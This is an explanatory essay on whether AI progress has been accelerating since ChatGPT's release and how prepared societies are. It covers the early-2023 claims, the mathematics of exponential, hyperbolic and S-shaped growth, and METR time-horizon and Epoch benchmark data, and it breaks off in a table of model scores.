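# Whether AI progress is accelerating this decade, and how prepared societies are for it

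## The claim of early 2023 and the steps of its argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that takes people thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. For more than a decade, its progress has come mostly from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to large amounts of data instead of following rules that engineers write for the task. The speed of that progress became a public question after the American company OpenAI opened its chatbot, ChatGPT, to anyone on the web on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, people inside and outside the AI companies were saying that progress was about to speed up and would keep doing so through the decade, and that societies were not ready.

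ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. By predicting one word after another, it can write an answer, a poem or a piece of code. Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. They measure the scale of a model's training by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

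### Brockman, Piper and Clark

Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, made the shortest version of the claim on the last day of 2022, when he tweeted, "2023 will make 2022 look like a sleepy year for AI advancement & adoption." Reason's *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords* called the prediction bold. Brockman was predicting both how good AI would become and how many people would use it, but he gave no measure for either. OpenAI was then preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and Brockman had presumably seen the model work, as outsiders could not.

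Kelsey Piper took up the tweet on the news site Vox in January. In *Think AI was impressive last year?* (Piper, 2023), she asked whether the world was ready, a question Brockman had left out. Her evidence for speed, which the outlet CivilMedia relayed in Macedonian, was that new models made benchmarks pointless almost as soon as researchers finished them. GPT-3 removed most of the limitations researchers had catalogued in OpenAI's GPT-2, and ChatGPT overcame most of those they had catalogued in GPT-3. Piper also made forecasts that readers could check at the end of the year, such as that more than one in ten software engineers would report regularly using a coding assistant. She thought a slower year would be good news because people would have time to study the models and learn how they break.

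Jack Clark spent four years at OpenAI before co-founding a competitor, Anthropic. On 12 February 2023, he described AI progress as roughly linear from the 1960s to 2010, exponential in the decade after that, and "compounding exponential" since 2021 or 2022. The Independent's *AI has started to display ‘compounding exponential’ progress* reported that he expected the next few years to bring "progress that intuitively feels nuts" and saw only "a very tiny sliver of time" in which to prepare. Exponential growth already compounds, so he presumably meant that the rate of growth is itself rising.

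Clark gave his reasons in the same thread, which the site Upcarta preserves. He wrote that language models had become good enough for researchers to train better models on text that language models had written. Models could also learn to use tools such as calculators. Researchers could draw out a model's judgments about which answers are better and use them to retrain it, a method that seemed to work better with larger models. These are all ways for AI to improve AI, and *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a collection of such papers from 2022, shows that the practice was by then fairly common. In October, Clark (2022) had already put "recursively self-improving" language models in the headline of his newsletter, *Import AI 308*. He pointed to a mechanism that could make progress accelerate, but he did not show that it had accelerated. He presented his three periods as a "mental model",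 without a data series behind them.

Brockman and Clark both worked for companies that sell AI. The blogger Willison (2025) tends to ignore such statements from AI labs, which are raising money and trying to influence policy, though he takes Clark more seriously than most because of the newsletter. Piper had no AI product to sell, and many other journalists shared her worry.

### What AI could do, and why ChatGPT changed the mood

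The technology in ChatGPT was not especially new. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, and MIT Technology Review (2022) described the chatbot as a slicker, tuned-up version of GPT-3, which dated from 2020. To tune the model, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used that model's scores to adjust the chatbot.

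ChatGPT could write essays and jokes, help with code and answer follow-up questions. It also produced plausible nonsense. It might fail to answer a question but answer it when it was reworded, and it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. OpenAI listed these faults in its announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the technology "incredibly limited".

ChatGPT widened access to AI because it was free and took instructions in plain language. It had a million users within days, according to Nieman Lab's *The year AI truly arrives and with it the reckoning* (2022). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). An economist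 writing in UVA Darden's *Economics of AI roundup* thought ChatGPT mattered because it gave people first-hand experience of AI, since technically it was one customised version of one language model among several.

Commentators reacted quickly to ChatGPT. Roose (2022), in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, judged it the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public, under a warning that "we may not be ready". Elon Musk tweeted that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. Altman agreed with regard to cybersecurity, and added that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what a human mind can) might come within a decade. Future Perfect's *ChatGPT has given everyone a glimpse at AI’s astounding progress* (2022) found at least a little substance in this exchange. In late January, on the way home from the World Economic Forum in Davos, *Fortune*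 editor-in-chief Shontell (2023) compared AI to a meteor in *ChatGPT shows that the A.I. revolution has arrived. We’re not ready*, and wrote that "we are not prepared".

This alarm is better evidence about public attention than about AI. Most people encountered more than two years of progress in a single week, so even steady progress would have looked to them like a leap. The next model, GPT-4, was a better test. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, wrote in Communications of the ACM that nobody could yet trust ChatGPT, but in the same article he guaranteed that GPT-4 would blow minds. According to figures that Global Player carried with a New York Times podcast, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, up from about the 10th for the previous model, and in the 88th on the law school admission test, up from the 40th. Those are large gains, but two scores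 on each exam are too few to show acceleration, and a percentile also depends on who else took the exam.

Later systems went beyond the chatbot of 2022 in two main ways. Reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a new instruction for each step. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer.

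### Capability, diffusion and adaptation

It is easy to confuse what AI can do with how widely people use it, or with how well society has adjusted to it. Programming shows why the differences matter.

Capability is what a system can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's launch included a sample in which a user pasted in faulty code. ChatGPT replied that more context would help, then wrongly said that the code never closed a certain channel (a link between two running parts of the program), though the code already contained an instruction to close it. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models have since gone well beyond that.

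Piper's forecast about one engineer in ten concerned diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, and it could have come true without any model getting better.

Adaptation covers the changes in laws, institutions, skills and habits that reduce a technology's harms or secure its benefits. Soon after ChatGPT's release, programmers began pasting its answers, many of them wrong, into Stack Overflow, a site where they help one another with code. Five days after the release, the site announced a temporary ban, as Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported. If the ban worked, five days was a very short response time (the time from when a problem can be noticed to when a working response is in place). But one website forbidding one use is about the easiest kind of adaptation. A new school curriculum or a liability law needs agreement from many more people.

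Public attention is a poor guide to AI progress. It jumped in December 2022, although the underlying model was most of a year old. At the end of 2025, Piper wrote in The Argument that most people could not name a single thing that had changed over the past year, even though the technology had improved massively in that time.

### The argument in five premises

None of the three statements contains the whole argument. The fullest version from those months came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, whom Piper, in *Can society adjust at the speed of artificial intelligence?*, interviewed on the day of GPT-4's release. Put together, the reasoning goes like this:

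1. AI capabilities grow exponentially or faster.
2. This growth will last through the decade.
3. New capabilities soon change science, the economy and daily life.
4. Societies adapt more slowly than that.
5. So harms will arrive before the responses to them.

**Exponential growth or faster.** Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same factor in each equal period, and faster than exponential when that factor increases. If yearly gains on a suitable measure stayed level, progress would be linear and the premise would be false. If the time that capability takes to double stayed constant, progress would be exponential, but Clark's stronger statement would be false. A benchmark can be an unsuitable measure because a model that scores 95% has almost nothing left to gain, so the curve flattens however good the next model is. It is also not obvious that one number can represent capability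 at all, since Bengio and colleagues found that systems that answer expert science questions have trouble counting the objects in a picture.

The argument also assumes that the trend will continue through the decade, though it could stop. Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible up to 2030: progress slows or plateaus because data or energy runs short, it continues at its recent pace, or it accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. The clearest evidence against the premise would be a run of frontier models trained with far more compute than their predecessors but only slightly more capable. About half of the time between early 2023 and 2030 has passed, so the forecast can already be partly checked.

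Karnofsky's case that radical change could come soon rests on AI speeding up science. If AI could do everything that human researchers do, there would be far more research. Better science would yield more hardware and more efficient software, which would run more AIs to do still more research. He thought the world people imagine thousands of years from now could then be ten years away, or even months, and asked how it would feel to live with economic growth of 100% or 1,000% a year instead of a few percent. But this loop needs AI that can do all of the research. If AI does only most of it, people may remain the bottleneck.

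So the premise would be doubtful if models became much better for years while scientific output and productivity hardly moved. The economist in UVA Darden's roundup expected roughly that for 2023, because investment in AI would have to double several more times before it showed up in figures for the whole economy. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* reports that Clark later predicted growth of 3–5%, well short of the 20–30% that some enthusiasts expect, because digital change is hard to carry into the physical world. Driverless taxis were also a precedent for delay. Tesla's chief executive had promised a million on the road by 2020, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) put the actual number at zero. Paid services have since come to several cities, but years late, and a similar delay would contradict the word "soon" in the claim.

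**Slow adaptation.** Karnofsky thought that society "just takes a while to adjust to anything". Governments take a long time to regulate most technologies, and people who are not early adopters take a long time to learn their pitfalls. Cases in which institutions kept up with new capabilities, or got quicker with practice, would count against this. Piper raised an objection, also made by people in the industry, that early release gives society more time to adjust. OpenAI describes its own policy as "iterative deployment", in which lessons from one release shape the safeguards of the next. Karnofsky replied to Piper that early release makes sense at some pace of progress, but that AI might move too fast for it. The disagreement is therefore about relative speed, and measuring how long responses take and how far AI advances in the meantime could in principle settle it.

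The claim that **harms will arrive before responses** is more a conclusion than a premise, and it doesn't require acceleration. Acceleration makes the problem worse, but steady progress would be enough if institutions responded too slowly to keep up. If capability doubles every year and a law takes three years, the systems in use when the law takes effect could be eight times as capable as those that prompted it. The conclusion does require an assumption missing from the other premises, that more capable AI does more harm unless someone acts. It would fail if serious harms were rare, if safeguards were ready in advance, or if defenders gained as much from AI as attackers did.

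Acting earlier would not solve the problem for governments, either. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work and late ones leave people exposed. The columnist Ezra Klein accepted the conclusion in March 2023. He believed the world was in a "potentially brief interregnum" before change became far faster than is safe, and in a column that Bownds (2023) excerpted, he called for faster adaptation or a collective decision to slow the technology down. Karnofsky was less sure of the outcome, allowing that people might do everything right and still face catastrophe, or "do basically nothing right and still be fine".

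## What it means for progress to accelerate

When Jack Clark used the phrase "compounding exponential" in February 2023, he did not say which quantity he meant. People call growth accelerating when its yearly increases get larger, when its doubling time gets shorter, or when it is on course to become infinite at a definite date. Ordinary exponential growth meets only the first and weakest of these definitions.

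### The knee that moves

A quantity that grows exponentially follows the formula y = A·e^(kt), where t is time, A is the size at time zero, e is about 2.718 and k is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every (ln 2)/k units of time, however large it already is. Waiting a fixed time multiplies y by a constant, as does measuring y in a smaller unit. Any stretch of the curve is therefore a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same duration, and no moment on the curve is special. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the curve becomes a straight line.

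On an ordinary graph the same curve seems to run flat and then turn upward at a point that people call the knee. The obvious candidate for this point is the place of sharpest bend. The curvature of a graph is y″/(1 + y′²)^(3/2), where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For an exponential, y″ equals k·y′, and a little calculus shows that the curvature peaks where the slope is 1/√2. The slope is A·k·e^(kt), so the sharpest bend comes at

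t = −ln(√2·A·k)/k.

But A depends on the unit used for task length. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months, so k is about 0.099 per month. The knee falls at a different time on each of three graphs of this same AI. On a graph in hours, A is 1 and the knee is 20 months in the future. On a graph in days of 24 hours, A is 1/24 and the knee is 52 months in the future. On a graph in minutes, the knee is already 21 months in the past. Switching from days to hours moves the knee 32 months earlier because a factor of 24 is about 4.6 doublings, each taking seven months. Measuring time in years instead of months would also move the knee by about 25 months.

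### Kurzweil and his critics

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the knee. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of a technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress grows exponentially. He added that success attracts money and people, which makes the growth rate itself increase, and that when one method reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. His best evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

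Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that technological change was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He expected it to become explosive soon after that. An illustration in the book marks the knee on a curve of "technology capability", plotted on a scale from 0 to 160 with no unit.

The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees. The apparent bend moves when the curve is replotted at another scale, and it always appears near the right-hand edge, so every generation can believe that it has just passed the bend. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had reviewed Kurzweil's book for a journal, agreed in a longer rebuttal, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), that the knee moves with the vertical scale and vanishes on a logarithmic plot.

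That objection is right, and it rules out any argument that a particular year matters because the curve turns there. It does not affect Kurzweil's figures for computers, because changing the units of a quantity does not change how long it takes to double.

His chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, is weaker evidence. It shows the gaps between great events shrinking steadily towards the present. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the chart as a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, with no exponential trend in it. If events happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are bound to shrink, from 900 years to 90. People also remember more events from the recent past, so a historian in 1900 could have drawn much the same line, ending in 1900. The historian Henry Adams did something similar in that decade with the doubling of coal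 output. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Three kinds of "faster"

**Larger steps.** A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year adds 1 in the first year and 16 in the fifth, though its growth rate stays the same. Steps can also get larger while the growth rate falls. World population growth peaked in the 1960s in percentage terms, but the number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990. Kurzweil's most quoted forecast, that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, depends mostly on larger steps. If the rate of progress doubled every ten years, with no increase in its growth rate, a century would bring about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate.

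A **shorter doubling time** means that the growth rate itself rises, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. This is the sense of "acceleration" worth keeping. Kurzweil's computers followed this pattern, and AI must too if Clark's stronger claim is true.

A quantity N grows hyperbolically when its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The formula is N = C/(T − t), where C is a constant, t is the current date, and T is the date at which N would become infinite. N doubles each time the time left before T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

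The table shows how many months each kind of growth takes to reach a given size if the first doubling takes a year. In the middle column, the second doubling takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on.

| Size | Constant doubling time | Shortening doubling time | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
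| 8 | 36 | 22 | 21 |
| 16 | 48 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 60 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 35.1 | 23.98 |
| Infinite | never | never | 24 |

The last two columns are almost the same for the first three doublings, even though only one of them reaches infinity. A few data points can therefore show that a doubling time is shortening, but not whether the growth will reach infinity.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, however extreme. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a growth rate becomes infinite. But Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, said he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can hardly see.

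In the best-known hyperbolic forecast, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people cooperate, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, so a larger population might grow faster instead of being held back by crowding. Their curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average and reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose Friday 13 November as the exact day because it was von Foerster's birthday. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the curve's doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 but would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

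The day passed three weeks ago with more than 8 billion people alive. The formula was fairly accurate for a generation, giving 5.0 billion for 1990, when the population was about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, more than three times the actual population. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) reports that its accuracy began to decline around 1993. The biologist Joel Cohen told her that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing phase of history as a universal law.

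A simple test for hyperbolic growth in a quantity N is to plot 1/N, which should fall in a straight line and reach zero on the date when N would become infinite. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, did this for world population and found a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000 that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000, the points depart from that line. He also found that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 on, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues had applied it to two thousand years. Neither the long record nor the close fit indicated that the pattern would end within a few decades.

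### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Its growth rate is k·(1 − N/M), where N is the current quantity, M is the ceiling and k is a constant. While N is small compared with M, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the curve is nearly exponential. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with a logistic curve that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

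| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 98% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 20% |

After six years and almost six doublings, the two curves are only about 6% apart, so a small measurement error would hide the difference. After ten years, one curve is twice as high as the other.

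One can tell exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth apart by plotting the growth rate against the size already reached. The points stay level for an exponential, climb for a hyperbola, and fall in a straight line for a logistic curve, reaching zero at the ceiling. But this works only with precise data or data from well up the curve, because a logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when the quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling. Otherwise, the ceiling has to be known from another source, as a biologist knows the size of the dish in which bacteria are growing.

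In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argued that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that its "knee" can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. At that point the exponential is already 15% above the S-curve, too far for anyone to confuse them. He also argued in 2012 that a process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its ceiling. If so, a technology that is already changing society should have only about a sevenfold increase left, or fourteenfold in his highest example, American oil production.

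The first step is plausible, since nothing physical grows forever. The second is much weaker because it assumes that impact depends on how much of the ceiling has been reached, when people are affected by the absolute amount. For example, a country with a million cars has traffic jams whether it will eventually have two million or two hundred million.

Modis's fits show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. He fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it levels off at no more than about 10 billion. When he used population since the time of Christ, in fifty-year steps, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. He put the uncertainty of that second ceiling at up to 75% either way, far too little to reconcile the two. He also expected a decade of slow growth in Internet use after its initial surge, but the number of users worldwide roughly doubled in the ten years after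 his chapter appeared.

Kurzweil accepted that single technologies follow S-curves. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued that each new technology starts a steeper curve and that the whole series grows exponentially. Modis replied that the series must itself level off. The same dispute has since arisen over AI. The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will follow a logistic curve and flatten near the limits of human knowledge. One reader agreed about the shape but expected the curve to level off far above human level. If that reader is right, the existence of a limit is little reassurance, and the debate should be about where it lies.

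### How steady growth can take people by surprise

Kurzweil defines the knee as the point where a trend becomes noticeable, which allows a more charitable reading. Growth may be steady, with people paying attention only once the quantity crosses a level that matters to them, such as an eight-hour working day. In the example of one-hour tasks and a seven-month doubling time, AI reaches a full day's work after 21 months and a 40-hour week after 37. The choice of unit doesn't affect these dates, because it rescales the threshold and the starting value equally.

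Kurzweil's own examples fit this reading. In his parable, a lake's owner leaves on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. He also notes that the number of Internet nodes (connected computers) quadrupled in two years in the 1980s, from 20,000 to 80,000, and did so again in two years a decade later, from 20 million to 80 million, but the public noticed only the second increase.

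The early spread of COVID-19 in Italy can serve as a test, because the authorities published daily counts of confirmed cases. Alarm should follow the number of cases if people react to a threshold, or a shortening doubling time if they react to acceleration.

| Period in 2020 | Confirmed cases | New cases a day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 1 March | 229 to 1,694 | 244 | 2.1 days |
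| 1 to 9 March | 1,694 to 9,172 | 935 | 3.3 days |
| 9 to 21 March | 9,172 to 53,578 | 3,700 | 4.7 days |

The government announced a national lockdown on 9 March, when hospitals in the north were running short of intensive-care beds. By then the doubling time had been getting longer for two weeks. The epidemic felt as if it were speeding up because the number of new cases each day was rising, but its proportional growth was slowing. The earliest figures probably exaggerate the slowdown, because health workers were then finding many older infections, but there is still no sign that proportional growth was accelerating.

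The threshold reading passes this test, although Italy had closed eleven northern towns on 23 February, when the whole country had only about 150 confirmed cases. Officials who understood how fast the virus could spread did not need to wait for the hospitals to fill. AI also has many thresholds, and a translator, a programmer and a surgeon will each say the change came at a different time. A rush of public alarm like that of December 2022 may therefore mean only that a steady trend has reached something many people care about.

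### When the scale makes the trend

A score that combines many tests usually lacks the natural units and natural zero that lengths, costs and head counts have. Its designers' choices can make steady progress look as if it were speeding up or slowing down.

Five models released a year apart might complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. An index that measures task length in hours would rise by more each year, while one that adds a point for each doubling would rise by one point a year. The share of a fixed test that each model solves could easily be 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%, with gains that first grow and then shrink. All three indexes are correct and rank the models in the same order.

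Multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change its doubling time, but adding a constant does. If 100 points were added to the hourly index, perhaps to make the scores look like those of an intelligence test, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would become 101, 102, 104, 108 and 116. Its yearly growth would then be about 1%, 2%, 4% and 7%. The growth rate would nearly double each year, which would look like dramatic acceleration to anyone who didn't know about the added points.

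Comparing leading models with weaker ones that trail them by a year or two can help expose such effects. If the scale is stretched at some level, each group should appear to speed up when it reaches that level, so the weaker models should speed up later. If both groups speed up at the same time while their scores are far apart, the scale is a much less likely cause.

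## Whether AI abilities have improved faster since 2023

On most measures that go back to early 2023, AI has improved faster since late 2024 than before. The evidence is strong for programming and mathematics but weak for most other work. The speed-up came later than Brockman and Clark expected, because the best published scores barely changed for most of 2023.

### Saturated benchmarks

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models get nearly everything right. They then write a harder one, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that high scores can also mislead. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test, though they were still useless for most tasks.

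Even before a benchmark saturates, its scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists the gains that leading models made in about ten months up to October 2025. Their scores rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level science questions. Which gain is larger depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. Right answers increased more on Humanity's Last Exam, about fivefold, but wrong answers fell more on GPQA Diamond, by about two fifths compared with about a fifth on Humanity's Last Exam.

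To try to get around this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a scale with no upper limit, and the research group Epoch AI found a way to combine many benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

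METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. Task lengths range from one second to more than 20 hours.

Each model then attempts each task several times, using tools, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to these results. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

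p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β to fit the model's record as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, and that an AI agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. The model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times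 are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code would be quicker.

### From seven months to about four

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, respectively.

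These are METR's estimates for some of the models. The last one dates from March 2026, after METR corrected a fitting mistake. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the estimates for the other recent models are probably a little high.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes |
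| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The horizon hardly changed in 2023. It then doubled about every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the second doubling time would be 130 days.

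Part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with a confidence interval of 129 to 211 days that includes the long-run figure of 196. On the new set, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure. METR had not set out to change the trend, but the new tasks lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5.

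The scale itself may also have contributed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through this easier range between mid-2024 and early 2025, the same period in which the horizon grew fastest.

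So the 89-day figure probably overstates the pace. But models passed the one-hour mark in early 2025, and the doubling time since then, which does not depend on the easy stretch before it, is roughly four months, still much shorter than seven. The old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A METR researcher forecast 24 hours to allow for some acceleration, but soon judged this too low in a follow-up titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

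### When the tasks ran out

METR needs tasks that a model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. By early 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and none took over 30 hours. People had completed just five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR relied on estimates of how long the others take.

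The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was correspondingly imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of five to 66 hours around the model's 12-hour horizon. In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how much its own choices affected the result. Oddly, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed lowered the horizon from 12 hours to nine, because a fitted curve with no failures on easy tasks to account for could drop more steeply and reach 50% sooner. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online cut the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. Most of that difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems at which the model is very good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

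METR's estimates of task length are another weak point. The analysis found that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is possible.

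Most of these problems make recent models look better than they are, and so exaggerate the acceleration, but they are too small to explain all of it. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time since GPT-4 is 138 days. If its horizon is only 6 hours, the doubling time is 158 days, still well under 196 days.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Some readers concluded that the model had exceeded what the test could measure. The critic Gary Marcus disagreed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that the tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if models must succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right, since the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. But METR finds much the same trend at 80% as at 50%, so the stricter standard shortens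 the horizons more than it changes how fast they grow.

METR responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of tests. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the longer tasks.

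### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, including saturated ones. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. In the version that Epoch AI uses for individual questions, the probability that a model answers correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

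Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 90%. On a hard test, the newer model scores 10% and the newest scores 50%. If a is 1 for both tests, the formula puts the newer model 2.2 units above the old one and the newest 2.2 units above the newer one. The old and newest models are then 4.4 units apart, even if they never took the same test.

Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like most combined scores, the ECI has no natural zero, so acceleration shows as a steeper line instead of a shorter doubling time. These are some of the models that held the highest score when they came out, from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026:

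| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

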